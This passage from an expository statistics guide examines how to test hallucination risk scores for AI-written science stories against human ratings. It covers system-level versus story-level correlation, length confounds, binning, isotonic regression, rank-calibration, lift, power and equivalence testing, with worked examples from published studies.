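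Averaging explains much of the improvement. Suppose differences between systems account for 20% of the variance in both scores and ratings, and the systems' true averages correlate at 0.9. Suppose also that the score can't distinguish between stories by the same system. The pooled correlation is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If each system writes 100 stories, most of the noise averages out, and the system-level correlation is about 0.87. A high system-level correlation is therefore very weak evidence that the score can pick the better of two drafts.

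Chhun and colleagues decided against within-prompt correlations because two stories from the same prompt need not resemble each other, whereas two translations of a sentence should. This objection is weaker for science stories about the same paper, which can differ in how they tell it but must all agree with it. The objection does support comparing stories that share an audience as well as a paper.

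One very bad system can also create most of a system-level correlation. Suppose five systems have these averages:

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk score | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Average human rating | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

If a score separates one bad system from four good ones but ranks the good ones in reverse order, Pearson's r can still be 0.99, while Spearman's rho is 0. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports a similar problem in machine translation. In a 2019 competition, leading metrics had correlations with human ratings as high as 0.9 across all systems, but some correlations were negative among the four best. People choosing a system are usually comparing good ones, so the correlation among those matters more.

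### Two results for the same story system

In their paper on StoryScore, Argese and colleagues compared their story writer before and after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task. Their no-hallucination score is based on unsupported names, and higher is better. The score averaged 0.957 on the test set before fine-tuning and 0.925 after, so by this measure fine-tuning made hallucination worse.

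*SciTeller* reports a smaller test, on three papers, with the opposite result. The system has a Splitter that plans the story and a Storyteller that writes it, and Argese and colleagues tried all four combinations.

| Splitter | Storyteller | No-hallucination score | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 0.962 | Selected |
| Fine-tuned | Pre-trained | 0.926 | Rejected |
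| Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | 1.000 | Good alternative |
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained | 0.958 | Rejected |

The fully fine-tuned version now leads the fully pre-trained one by only 0.004. Each average covers just three stories, so one more unsupported name in a story with 20 names would lower the average by about 0.017, four times the gap. The larger test set is better evidence, although the StoryScore paper gives no margin of error for its averages either.

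Argese and colleagues say that fine-tuning consistently reduces hallucinations, but their table supports this only for the Storyteller. Fine-tuning the Splitter lowered the no-hallucination score both times, by 0.032 and 0.038.

The verdicts concerned much more than hallucination, so they are a poor substitute for human ratings of it. The authors read all 12 stories and rejected two versions mainly because instructions from the prompt had leaked into the text and the writing was repetitive. A story can have these faults without containing hallucinations. Both accepted versions do have higher no-hallucination scores than both rejected ones, but with four systems this would happen by chance one time in six.

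### Giving every system the same sources

Averages are easier to compare if every system writes about the same papers. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, for example, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 language models the same 80 prompts, in tasks such as fiction writing and analogy, and automatically scored each response for imagination and hallucination. An addition counted as imaginative only if the prompt allowed it. Two people also rated the responses on both qualities.

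| Rank correlation with the average human rating | Single responses | Model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Hallucination | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Here, unlike in Chhun's study, the correlations are lower for averages than for single responses. The hallucination figures are also slightly inflated, because the scoring boundaries were partly based on one person's ratings. The hallucination correlation with the other person's ratings alone is 0.63 for both averages and single responses.

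The drop for imagination makes sense because the models' averages barely differ. Prompts account for 74.5% of the variance in imagination scores and models for 0.41%. The remaining 25.1% is noise and differences in how models handle particular prompts. Averaging over 80 prompts divides this remainder by 80, leaving 0.31%, so the reliability of the model averages is 0.41/(0.41 + 0.31), or 0.57.

If each model had answered its own random set of 80 prompts, differences between prompts would have added another 74.5/80 = 0.93 to the noise, and reliability would have fallen to 0.25. Even with the same prompts, Tang and colleagues could distinguish only 54 of 1,653 pairs of models by their imagination scores, and none when they ignored which prompt each score came from.

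The large differences between prompts also make the 0.72 correlation harder to interpret, because some of it may come from prompts that lead to more imaginative answers from every model. Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt would show whether the score can distinguish the more imaginative of two answers to the same prompt.

### Length as a shared cause

Some features affect both a score and the labels used to test it. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in question answering, where researchers often test uncertainty scores against automatic labels for whether an answer is correct. Random labelling errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any score, but errors that depend on something that also affects the score, such as length, can make a poor score look good or a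 good one look poor.

Many common labels depend on length. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, tends to mark long answers as wrong even when they are right. Some uncertainty scores also rise with length, because they multiply the probabilities of all the words. Such a score can then agree with ROUGE-L about a long, correct answer because length biases both in the same direction.

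Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers. Answer length alone did well with labels based on word overlap but came last with labels from language-model judges. The judges' labels also best matched those people gave to 450 answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* found large and sometimes inconsistent length effects. The correlation between length and Eigenscore, a detector based on a model's internal signals, was 0.83 for one model and 0.89 for another. For perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, the correlations were 0.84 and −0.42. On one dataset, replacing ROUGE-L labels with a language model's labels lowered perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584. In another experiment, repeating the sentences in the answers raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, even though this added no information.

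However, length was still informative with the better labels. For one model, the average length of several answers to a question had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.694 for Eigenscore. Length can rank last in a comparison and still do far better than guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

Human ratings of stories could have the same problem. A rater who dislikes long stories might give them worse hallucination ratings, which would make any risk score that rises with length look more accurate than it is. A tired rater might miss errors near the end of a long story, which would make the same score seem to overstate the risk. Santilli and colleagues point out that the problem applies to any influence that the two measures share. For science stories, audience is an obvious candidate, since a rater who finds metaphors irritating may give worse ratings to the same stories that a score flags for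 using metaphors.

The simplest check is to test length alone as a risk score. If length matches the human ratings as well as the real score does, the real score may be adding nothing. Comparing only stories of similar length is better, if there are enough of them.

### Partial correlation

Partial correlation is a way to allow for length without discarding stories. It uses a straight line to predict the scores from length and another to predict the ratings from length, then correlates what is left over. If x is the score, y the rating and z the length, the result is

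r(xy, given z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)] / √{[1 − r(xz)²][1 − r(yz)²]}.

Suppose the score and rating correlate at 0.4, the score and length at 0.6, and the rating and length at 0.5. The partial correlation between score and rating, controlling for length, is (0.4 − 0.3)/√(0.64 × 0.75), or 0.14, so length can explain most of the original correlation. The same formula works for audience, with expert stories coded as 0 and public stories as 1. In the earlier eight-story example, controlling for audience raises the correlation from 0.09 to 1.

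Such corrections can remove too much. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models may write more to keep a false answer coherent. If hallucination itself makes stories longer, correcting for length removes some of what the score should detect. The correction can also remove too little if the relationship with length is curved, or if the measured variable is a poor stand-in for the real cause.

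Tang and colleagues' study shows how much the choice of control matters. Across the 79 models, automatic imagination and hallucination scores had a correlation of about −0.41, so the more imaginative models tended to hallucinate less. The correlation barely changed after controlling for response length and release date, but it shrank to −0.09 after controlling for general capability.

That could simply mean better models are both more imaginative and more accurate. But the capability measure was partly a measure of imagination, so controlling for it may have removed some of the relationship they were studying. Tang and colleagues therefore rely more on comparisons within prompts. The correlation was negative for all 55 prompts with enough variation, with a median of −0.63.

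This rules out differences between prompts as the explanation, but the same automatic system produced both scores. When people rated both qualities, the correlation across models was −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.11. The human ratings are too uncertain to support the paper's claim that imagination is the "antidote" to hallucination, and even a clear correlation couldn't establish it.

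### A validation on 50 responses

In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edited prompts to make a model hallucinate and kept the response that a language-model judge scored as worst on a scale from 0 to 100. To check the judge's scores, one expert independently rescored 50 of these responses.

| Type of hallucination | Responses | Rank correlation | Median difference in score |
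|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 25 | 0.60 | 3 points |
| Errors of interpretation or reasoning | 25 | 0.79 | 5 points |
| Both together | 50 | 0.68 | 4 points |

Pooling the two types did little harm here, since the pooled correlation lies between the correlations for each type. With only 25 responses of each type, the difference between 0.60 and 0.79 could easily be due to chance.

The small differences between the judge's scores and the human scores are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The judge gave 41 of the 50 responses at least 80 points, because Lee and colleagues had selected responses with high scores. A judge that always answered 90 would be within 10 points of any human score from 80 to 100. The rank correlations are better evidence, but they are based on responses to different prompts, so they don't show whether the judge can choose the better of two responses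 to the same prompt.

Lee and colleagues also gave 200 of the edited prompts to five models. The models looked similar overall, as each gave between 107 and 114 responses that scored at least 80. But the rank correlations between any two models' scores on the same prompts were only 0.04 to 0.19, so prompts that caused problems for one model often didn't for another.

All five models scored at least 80 on twenty of the prompts. If the models had failed independently, there would have been about 11 such prompts. The models therefore seem to share some weaknesses, and noise in the judge's scores may be hiding others.

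## Comparing groups of stories by score

Two risk scores can both have a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings even if one orders stories fairly well across the whole scale and the other only picks out the worst stories. To tell these cases apart, we can sort the stories by score, divide them into bins of neighbouring scores, and compare the average human rating in each bin.

### Two kinds of bin

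Equal-count bins each hold the same number of stories, or as close to it as possible, while equal-width bins each cover the same range of scores, however many stories fall into them. For example, dividing ten stories into three equal-count bins gives bins of 3, 4 and 3.

| Kind of bin | Stories | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Equal count, lowest scores | A, B, C | 1.33 |
| Equal count, middle | D, E, F, G | 2.75 |
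| Equal count, highest | H, I, J | 3.67 |
| Equal width, 0 to 0.2 | A, B | 1.5 |
| Equal width, 0.2 to 0.4 | C, D, E, F | 2.0 |
| Equal width, 0.4 to 0.6 | G, H, I | 4.0 |
| Equal width, 0.6 to 0.8 | J | 3.0 |

The average rises from each equal-count bin to the next. With equal-width bins, it falls in the last bin, but only because of story J.

The edges of equal-count bins depend on the sample. H, at 0.48, is in the top bin only because it has the third-highest score. If next month's stories all scored above 0.5, three in every ten would still be in the top bin. The 0.48 edge is relative to this sample and becomes an absolute threshold only if an editor applies it to new stories. Squaring every score doesn't change the equal-count bins, but it puts seven of the ten stories in the lowest equal-width bin.

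### Four shapes with one correlation

Suppose researchers test four risk scores on a large set of stories, using five equal-count bins. These averages are invented:

| Shape | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Plateau | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Signal only at the top | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Reversal | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

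If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 in each case, the Pearson correlation between bin number and rating is 0.47 for all four.

The second score separates the best and worst stories from the rest but doesn't distinguish among those in the middle. The third helps an editor decide which fifth of the stories to check, but it doesn't help in choosing between two stories in the other four-fifths. An editor who used the fourth to check only the highest-scoring stories would miss the worst group, which is in bin 4.

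### Bin edges that create a trend

Bins are easy to misuse, even by accident. Scientific American's *Bigger Plates, More Food* gives an invented example with ten diners. Diners with small, medium and large plates eat an average of 10, 11 and 12 ounces, respectively. Moving the size limits of the medium group by a fraction of an inch puts one big eater in the small-plate group and one light eater in the large-plate group, and the averages reverse to 12, 11 and 10.

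A larger sample doesn't prevent this. According to the University of Texas' *Dividing a Continuous Variable into Categories*, the statistician Howard Wainer and two colleagues argued in 2006 that, with enough data on two unrelated quantities, someone can find one grouping in which the averages rise and another in which they fall. *Potential fitting biases resulting from grouping data into variable width bins* (2012) describes a similar danger in physics, where researchers who choose the bin edges that best suit a wrong model will accept that model too often.

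Researchers should therefore fix the bins before they see the ratings. They should also report how many stories each bin holds and how uncertain its average is. For the three equal-count bins, the usual 95% intervals, cut off at the ends of the rating scale, are very wide:

| Bin | Stories | Average rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 3 | 1.33 | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| Middle | 4 | 2.75 | 1.2 to 4.3 |
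| Highest | 3 | 3.67 | 1.0 to 5.0 |

The equal-width bin that holds only J has no interval at all, because one rating gives no idea of the spread.

Fixing the bins in advance prevents cherry-picking, but the choice may still be unlucky. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted how often it rained in Niamey, Niger, against the forecast chance of rain. The same forecasts produced drastically different plots with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The 10-bin plot had a sharp spike at a forecast of about 25%, where a bin held very few forecasts.

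Repeating the analysis with other bins and reporting all the results is therefore worthwhile. Five equal-count bins of the ten stories have averages of 1.5, 2.0, 2.0, 3.5 and 4.0. Equal-width bins of 0.25 give 1.33, 2.8 and 4.0 if D, which scores exactly 0.25, goes in the middle bin. Bins of 0.1 give 1.5, 2.0, 2.0, 3.5 and 5.0, then an empty bin, then 3.0. The averages generally rise with every choice of bins, but they fall at the top only when J has a bin to itself.

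If there are too few bins, a bin can average over a real change, but if there are too many, each average is mostly noise. The University of Texas page shows the first error with the times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which cluster around two values. The two peaks are clear in a histogram with 14 bins but not visible in one with five. Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019), in *On Binscatter*, note that economists usually pick 10 or 20 bins by habit, and derive a formula that balances the two errors for a given data set.

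### Why binned averages look so convincing

Averaging within groups removes most of the scatter, so a weak relation can look strong. Wilke (2013), in *Common errors in statistical analyses*, simulated 10,000 pairs of values with a correlation of 0.10. A plot of all the pairs shows no visible trend, but when Wilke sorted them into ten equal-count bins, the averages rose clearly from the lowest bin to the highest.

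Given the simulation's settings, the ten pairs of averages should correlate at about 0.96. But if the values were risk scores and ratings, a story from the top tenth would have a worse rating than one from the bottom tenth only about 61% of the time, not much better than guessing. Averaging is also why scores appear to match ratings better for whole systems than for single stories.

Wilke's plot also seems to bend at the top and bottom bins, although the simulated relation was a straight line. The bend appears because the plot spaces the bins evenly, while extreme scores are more spread out. The average scores of the top two bins are nearly three times as far apart as those of the middle two. Plotting each point at its bin's average score would remove the bend.

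Wilke concludes that binned plots are misleading and readers should ask for the full scatter plot and the correlation. Cattaneo and colleagues defend binned plots as a sound estimate of the average outcome at each value, but warn that they do not display the data. In their simulation, four data sets with very different amounts of scatter gave the same binned plot. Both points seem right. A binned plot shows how the average rating changes with the score, while the correlation or pairwise accuracy shows how far an editor can trust the score on one story.

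Binning also discards every comparison within a bin. With three equal-count bins, this removes 12 of the 45 pairs of stories, including four of the six that the score orders incorrectly. Among pairs that people rated differently, the score correctly orders 27 of the 29 from different bins (93%), compared with 84% when pairs within bins are included.

Controlling for length needs care when stories are grouped by score. Economists often remove the effect of a third variable from both quantities, as a partial correlation does, and then bin what is left. Cattaneo and colleagues show that this can badly distort the shape of the plot if the relation is curved and the third variable is correlated with the score. They recommend estimating the bin averages and the effect of the third variable together.

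### The best non-decreasing fit

Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins. It looks for the values that come closest to the ratings without ever falling as the score rises. In the notation of Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, it chooses r₁, r₂, … rₙ to minimise

Σwᵢ(yᵢ − rᵢ)², with r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ,

where yᵢ is a rating, or a bin's average rating, and wᵢ is its weight.

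The usual way to find the answer is to merge neighbours that are in the wrong order. The four equal-width bins have averages of 1.5, 2.0, 4.0 and 3.0 and hold 2, 4, 3 and 1 stories:

1. From 1.5 to 2.0 and from 2.0 to 4.0 the averages rise, so they stay as they are.
2. From 4.0 to 3.0 they fall, so the last two bins merge. Their weighted average is (3 × 4.0 + 1 × 3.0)/4 = 3.75.
3. The merged value is still above 2.0, so the procedure stops. If it had dropped below 2.0, those bins would have merged too.

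The fitted values are 1.5, 2.0, 3.75 and 3.75. Without the weights, the merged value would be 3.5, because story J alone would count as much as G, H and I together.

The same procedure works on the ten separate ratings, without binning them first. The fitted values are 1 for A, 1.5 for B and C, 2.33 for D to F, 3.5 for G and H, and 4 for I and J. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend isotonic regression for forecasts because it doesn't require choosing the number of bins. On 86 rain forecasts from Niamey, it gave every forecast between about 40% and 81% the same value, 48%. Within that range, a higher forecast did not reliably mean a higher chance of rain. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the method beyond yes-or-no outcomes, and notes that the fitted line is flat wherever the outcome really falls as the forecast rises.

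Isotonic regression can't show a reversal. If a score ranked ten stories in exactly the wrong order, the fit would be a flat line. The fit can also rise when the ratings are pure noise. If ten different ratings are shuffled at random, it will have at least one upward step nine times in ten. The unmerged averages should therefore appear beside the fit.

The fit also makes the score look better than it is. Berta and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, the fit never lowers the AUROC on the data used to make it. If a rating of 3 or more counts as hallucinated, the fit merges D, E and F and turns the score's only two mistakes into ties. With half credit for ties, the AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.96, although the fit adds no information about the stories. A fair test would apply the fitted steps to new stories.

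### A test for ordered groups

The Jonckheere-Terpstra test asks whether ratings tend to rise from one bin to the next by more than chance would explain. It compares every story with every story in a higher bin. A pair counts 1 if the story in the higher bin has the worse rating, ½ if the ratings are equal, and 0 otherwise. For the three equal-count bins:

- Lowest and middle: 11 out of 12
- Lowest and highest: 9 out of 9
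- Middle and highest: 9 out of 12

The total, J, is 29 out of a possible 33. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics program, gives the value expected if the bins did not differ:

E = (n² − Σg²)/4 = (100 − 34)/4 = 16.5,

where n is the number of stories and g is the number in each bin. The variance also depends on t, the number of stories that share each rating:

variance = A/72 + B/[36n(n − 1)(n − 2)] + C/[8n(n − 1)]

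- A = n(n − 1)(2n + 5) − Σg(g − 1)(2g + 5) − Σt(t − 1)(2t + 5) = 1,812
- B = Σg(g − 1)(g − 2) × Σt(t − 1)(t − 2) = 432
- C = Σg(g − 1) × Σt(t − 1) = 336

This gives a variance of 25.65 and a standard deviation of 5.06. J is (29 − 16.5)/5.06 = 2.47 standard deviations above its expected value, and the normal approximation gives a probability of about 0.007 for a J at least this large. An exact count is better with so few stories. Only 18 of the 4,200 ways to divide the ten ratings among the bins give a J of 29 or more, a probability of 0.004.

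The wide intervals around the averages did not rule out a trend, because the test uses the order of all three bins at once. But a low probability doesn't mean the trend is strong, since Wilke's correlation of only 0.10 was highly significant with 10,000 pairs. It also doesn't mean the average rises from each bin to the next, because a large sample with the reversal shown earlier would probably pass the test. The calculation also treats the stories as independent, which is doubtful when several retell the same paper.

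The test is closely related to Kendall's tau. *The Asymptotic Normality and Consistency of Kendall's Test Against Trend* (Terpstra, 1952) covers the case where one of the two rankings has ties, and putting stories in the same bin ties their scores. If each of the ten stories has its own bin, the result is 2.41 standard deviations instead of 2.47. Binning adds almost nothing here, so it is simpler to test the original scores.

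### Rank-calibration

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, use bins to check whether higher uncertainty goes with lower quality on average. They call an uncertainty measure with this property rank-calibrated. Unlike ordinary calibration, rank-calibration works on any scale and does not require dividing answers into right and wrong.

They wanted to avoid that division because it can determine which measure performs best. They had GPT-3.5-turbo answer trivia questions and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for its overlap with a reference answer. A measure based on the probability of the model's words had a lower AUROC than the others when the overlap required to count as correct was below 0.2, but the highest when it was above 0.8.

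To define the error, let reg(u) be the average quality of answers with uncertainty u. If quality always falls as uncertainty rises, an answer whose uncertainty is among the lowest 10% has an expected quality among the highest 10%. In general,

P(U ≤ u) = P(reg(U) ≥ reg(u)).

The rank-calibration error is the average gap between the two sides. To estimate it from a sample:

1. Sort the answers by uncertainty and divide them into equal-count bins.
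2. Find each bin's average uncertainty and average quality.
3. For each bin, find the share of the other bins whose uncertainty is the same or lower.
4. Find the share of the other bins whose quality is the same or higher.
5. Take the difference between the two shares, ignoring its sign, and average it over all the answers.

For the ten stories, the risk score takes the place of uncertainty, and a lower rating means higher quality. With five bins, the result is:

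| Stories | Average rating | Other bins with lower scores | Other bins with equal or better ratings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| E, F | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| G, H | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| I, J | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The error is 0.25/5 = 0.05, all from the tie between the second and third bins. The error is 0 with bins of 3, 4 and 3 stories, and 0.17 with one story per bin. An error of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the score orders every pair of stories correctly, and errors are comparable only if the bins are the same.

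High errors are harder to interpret than low ones. In theory, a measure unrelated to quality and one that ranks everything backwards both have an error of ½. In a sample, however, noise puts the unrelated measure's bins in a random order, which gives an error of about a third. A result near 0.3 is therefore very poor, even though it may not look it.

Some of the measures that Huang and colleagues tested did that badly. In their tests, the best measure also depended on the questions. For the model Llama-2-chat, the word-probability measure had an error of 0.05 on one set of questions and 0.21 on another. A measure based on how much repeated answers differ had errors of 0.18 and 0.04 on the same two sets.

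Even without the threshold, the results depended on how researchers measured quality. On the first set of questions, the repeated-answers measure had an error of 0.07 with one automatic measure of quality and 0.29 with another. Huang and colleagues did not use human ratings, and they say their estimate still needs a thorough statistical analysis. With stories, human ratings could directly replace the automatic measures, but small bins would make the order of the averages unreliable.

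### Bins based on the human ratings

Bins can also be based on the human ratings instead of the score. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) group texts by their median human rating, then compare the distribution of all the human ratings in each bin with that of all the ratings from a language-model judge. This method suits a judge that uses the same scale as the raters, and it doesn't treat disagreement between raters as error.

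If Pʰ and Pᵐ are the two distributions in a bin and Q is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS = ½Σ Pʰ log₂(Pʰ/Q) + ½Σ Pᵐ log₂(Pᵐ/Q).

It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they share no ratings. The overall result is the average over the bins, weighted by the number of texts in each.

Suppose people give every text in a bin a 3, while the judge gives 3 half the time and 4 half the time. The divergence is 0.31. It would also be 0.31 if the judge gave 1 instead of 4, because the formula doesn't account for how far apart two ratings are. The divergence can also fail to reflect mistakes about single texts. If people rate one story 2, 3, 3 and another 3, 3, 4, and the judge gives each story the other's ratings, the divergence is 0. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and recommend reporting correlations alongside the divergence.

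Plots of the distributions can be more useful than the divergence between them. The model Mistral Large rated the coherence of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the experts' median ratings. A plot of the ratings shows that Mistral never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, while the experts' median rating was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

Elangovan and colleagues also split texts by how much the raters agreed. In one test, five people and the model Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether one sentence follows from another, much as an entailment check does. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

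| Agreement among the five people | Share of items | People with each other | Model with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to match the majority slightly better than people match each other. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion caused by the items on which people disagree. In a simulation with enough uncertain items, even random labels could seem to agree with people better than people agreed with each other, because two of any three yes-or-no answers must match.

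The comparison in the second row is less fair than it looks, because that row includes only items on which all five people agreed. The model's agreement with the majority is highest on those items. More importantly, it still gave a different answer from all five people on 11% of them, and rater noise is a poor explanation for those errors.

A test on stories could use the same split by rater agreement, but a higher correlation on the stories that raters agree about could have more than one cause. Raters tend to agree more at the ends of the scale, so these stories may differ more from one another. When Mistral rated the relevance of summaries, its rank correlation with the experts was 0.71 where all three experts agreed and 0.42 where they agreed least. Less noise in the ratings and a wider spread of quality could both contribute to that gap.

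### The riskiest fifth

An editor with time to check only a few stories needs to know how bad the highest-scoring ones are. The usual measure is lift, which is the share of bad texts in the top-scoring group divided by the share in the whole set. Stories I and J are the top fifth of the ten invented stories by score. If a rating of 3 or more counts as bad, both are bad, compared with half of all the stories, so the lift is 2. If only a rating of 4 or more counts, half of the top group is bad, compared with a fifth of all the stories, so the lift is 2.5. Comparing average ratings avoids the need for a cut-off. I and J average 4.0, and all ten stories average 2.6.

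In *HaluNet*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a risk score this way against human labels. HaluNet is a small network that uses signals inside the model that wrote an answer, such as word probabilities, to estimate the answer's hallucination risk. Three annotators checked 300 answers to factual questions, and 284 remained after ambiguous ones were removed. The AUROC was 0.874. Of the 57 answers with the highest scores, 96.5% were wrong, a lift of 2.06.

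A lift of 2.06 may sound modest, but about 47% of all the answers were wrong, so even a perfect score could not have exceeded 2.14. This ceiling makes lifts hard to compare across data sets:

| Source of the questions | Answers | Wrong in the top fifth | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97 | 95.0% | 1.96 |
| SQuAD | 93 | 89.5% | 2.13 |
| TriviaQA | 94 | 100% | 2.00 |

SQuAD has the highest lift and the lowest share of wrong answers in its top fifth. The score did as well as possible on TriviaQA.

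The other published figures show that the error rate also rises with the score below the top fifth. In the lower-scoring half, 17.6% of the answers were wrong, which leaves about 62% wrong among the 85 answers between that half and the top fifth. In the top fifth, 96% were wrong.

The 96.5% would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Tong and colleagues chose the answers so that about half would be wrong. When they tested HaluNet on SQuAD answers from Llama3-8B, which was given the relevant passage, a model judge marked only 17.1% of the answers as wrong. The lift was higher, at 2.87, but that means only about 49% of the top fifth were wrong.

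HaluNet also scores short answers, not stories. It reads at most 50 tokens, so it would cut off a science story after the first few sentences.

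## Reading a weak or absent association

Suppose an editor has people rate 76 science stories, the number Argese and colleagues used to try out StoryScore, and Spearman's rho between the risk score and the ratings is only 0.05. The score may be useless, but there may also have been too few stories to detect a real association, or something about the stories or ratings may have hidden it. The number of stories is the easiest of these to check.

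### How far off a correlation can be

Rho for the ten invented stories is 0.78, but ten other stories from the same writers could easily give a different value. To get an approximate 95% interval, statisticians convert rho to a scale on which its errors roughly follow a bell curve:

z = ½ ln[(1 + rho)/(1 − rho)], with standard error √[(1 + rho²/2)/(n − 3)].

For the ten stories, z is 1.04 and the standard error is 0.43, so the interval for z runs from 0.20 to 1.89. Converting these limits back to rho gives an interval of 0.19 to 0.96, so the score's association with the human ratings could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

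The 76 stories gave a rho of 0.05, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.27, which rules out a strong association but not a modest one. The power of a test is the chance of a significant result when an association exists. With 76 stories, power reaches the usual target of 80% only if the true correlation is at least about 0.32. If the true correlation were 0.2, the result would not be significant about 59% of the time, and the editor would need about 194 stories to reach 80% power.

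These figures are calculated as if every story were independent, so they overstate the precision when several stories share a source. Suppose the 76 stories retell 19 papers, four stories each, and half the variation in both scores and ratings comes from differences between papers. If scores and ratings are otherwise unrelated, the 76 stories give only as much precision as 76/(1 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 43, independent stories, and the interval widens to between −0.25 and 0.34.

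Resampling by source allows for this without a formula:

1. Draw 19 papers at random from the 19, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the stories about each paper drawn.
3. Calculate rho.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing single stories would break up the groups and usually make the interval too narrow. Drawing whole papers requires a fair number of papers, though. With the three papers behind the ten invented stories, there are only ten different sets to draw, and one draw in nine picks the same paper three times.

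### "Not significant" and "negligible"

With 76 separate stories, a rho of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.67. This non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with zero, which is not enough to report "no association". An association can be called negligible only if the data are also incompatible with any value large enough to be useful.

Equivalence testing checks whether an association is too small to matter. Before seeing any ratings, the editor chooses the smallest association worth having, say 0.2. The usual test is whether the association's 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

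| Stories | Observed rho | 90% interval | Significantly different from 0? | Shown to be smaller than 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.52 to 0.59 | No | No |
| 76 | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.24 | No | No |
| 400 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.19 | Yes | Yes |

With 2,000 stories, the association is real but too small to matter by the editor's own standard.

A risk score is only useful if it rises with the ratings, so the editor can use a one-sided test of the correlation's upper limit. If the true correlation is zero, the editor needs about 68 stories for an 80% chance of ruling out a correlation of 0.3 or higher, about 154 for 0.2, and about 620 for 0.1.

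The share of pairs that a score puts in the right order can help in setting the limit. If scores and ratings follow bell curves, that share is about 53% at a correlation of 0.1, 56% at 0.2 and 60% at 0.3. An editor choosing between two drafts might see no point in a score that is right 56% of the time. The limit has to be set before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, with the 76 stories, someone who wanted to dismiss the score could choose 0.25 and call the association negligible, and someone who wanted to keep it could choose 0.2 and call the question open.

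### A high correlation from six stories

Small samples also make strong results hard to interpret. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a measure of tension in fiction, not hallucination. After each sentence of a story, a language model predicts the ending 100 times, and a second model compares the predictions with the actual ending. The story's score is the average share of predictions that fail. Five humanities experts rated six generated stories from 1 to 5 for how well they sustained tension.

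| Tension score | 0.449 | 0.527 | 0.685 | 0.694 | 0.858 | 0.865 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

Rho is high, at 0.657, but it comes from only six stories. Six ratings can be ordered in 720 ways, and 126 of those orders give a rho at least this far from zero, so the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.18. Sui and colleagues report 0.156, which matches a standard approximation that is inaccurate for so few stories. Their interval for rho, from resampling the stories, runs from −0.50 to 1.00.

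The paper reports that the result is not significant. Six items can produce a significant rho, contrary to the paper's claim, but only if the two orders match almost perfectly. A rho of 0.886 would have had a p-value of 0.03.

To make up for the lack of power, Sui and colleagues compare the score and the ratings in several other ways. The two agree on 11 of the 15 pairs of stories, but if they were unrelated, 11 or more pairs would agree 14% of the time. The score and ratings also agree on the five pairs with the widest gaps in score. The paper describes the four disagreements as cases where the scores were close, but one of them has the sixth-widest gap, 0.236, which is only slightly smaller than the fifth-widest, 0.245. All these comparisons use the same six stories, so they can't replace a larger sample.

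A larger sample need not have been very large. If the true correlation is about 0.66, fewer than 20 stories would give 80% power.

### A low correlation with a doubtful p-value

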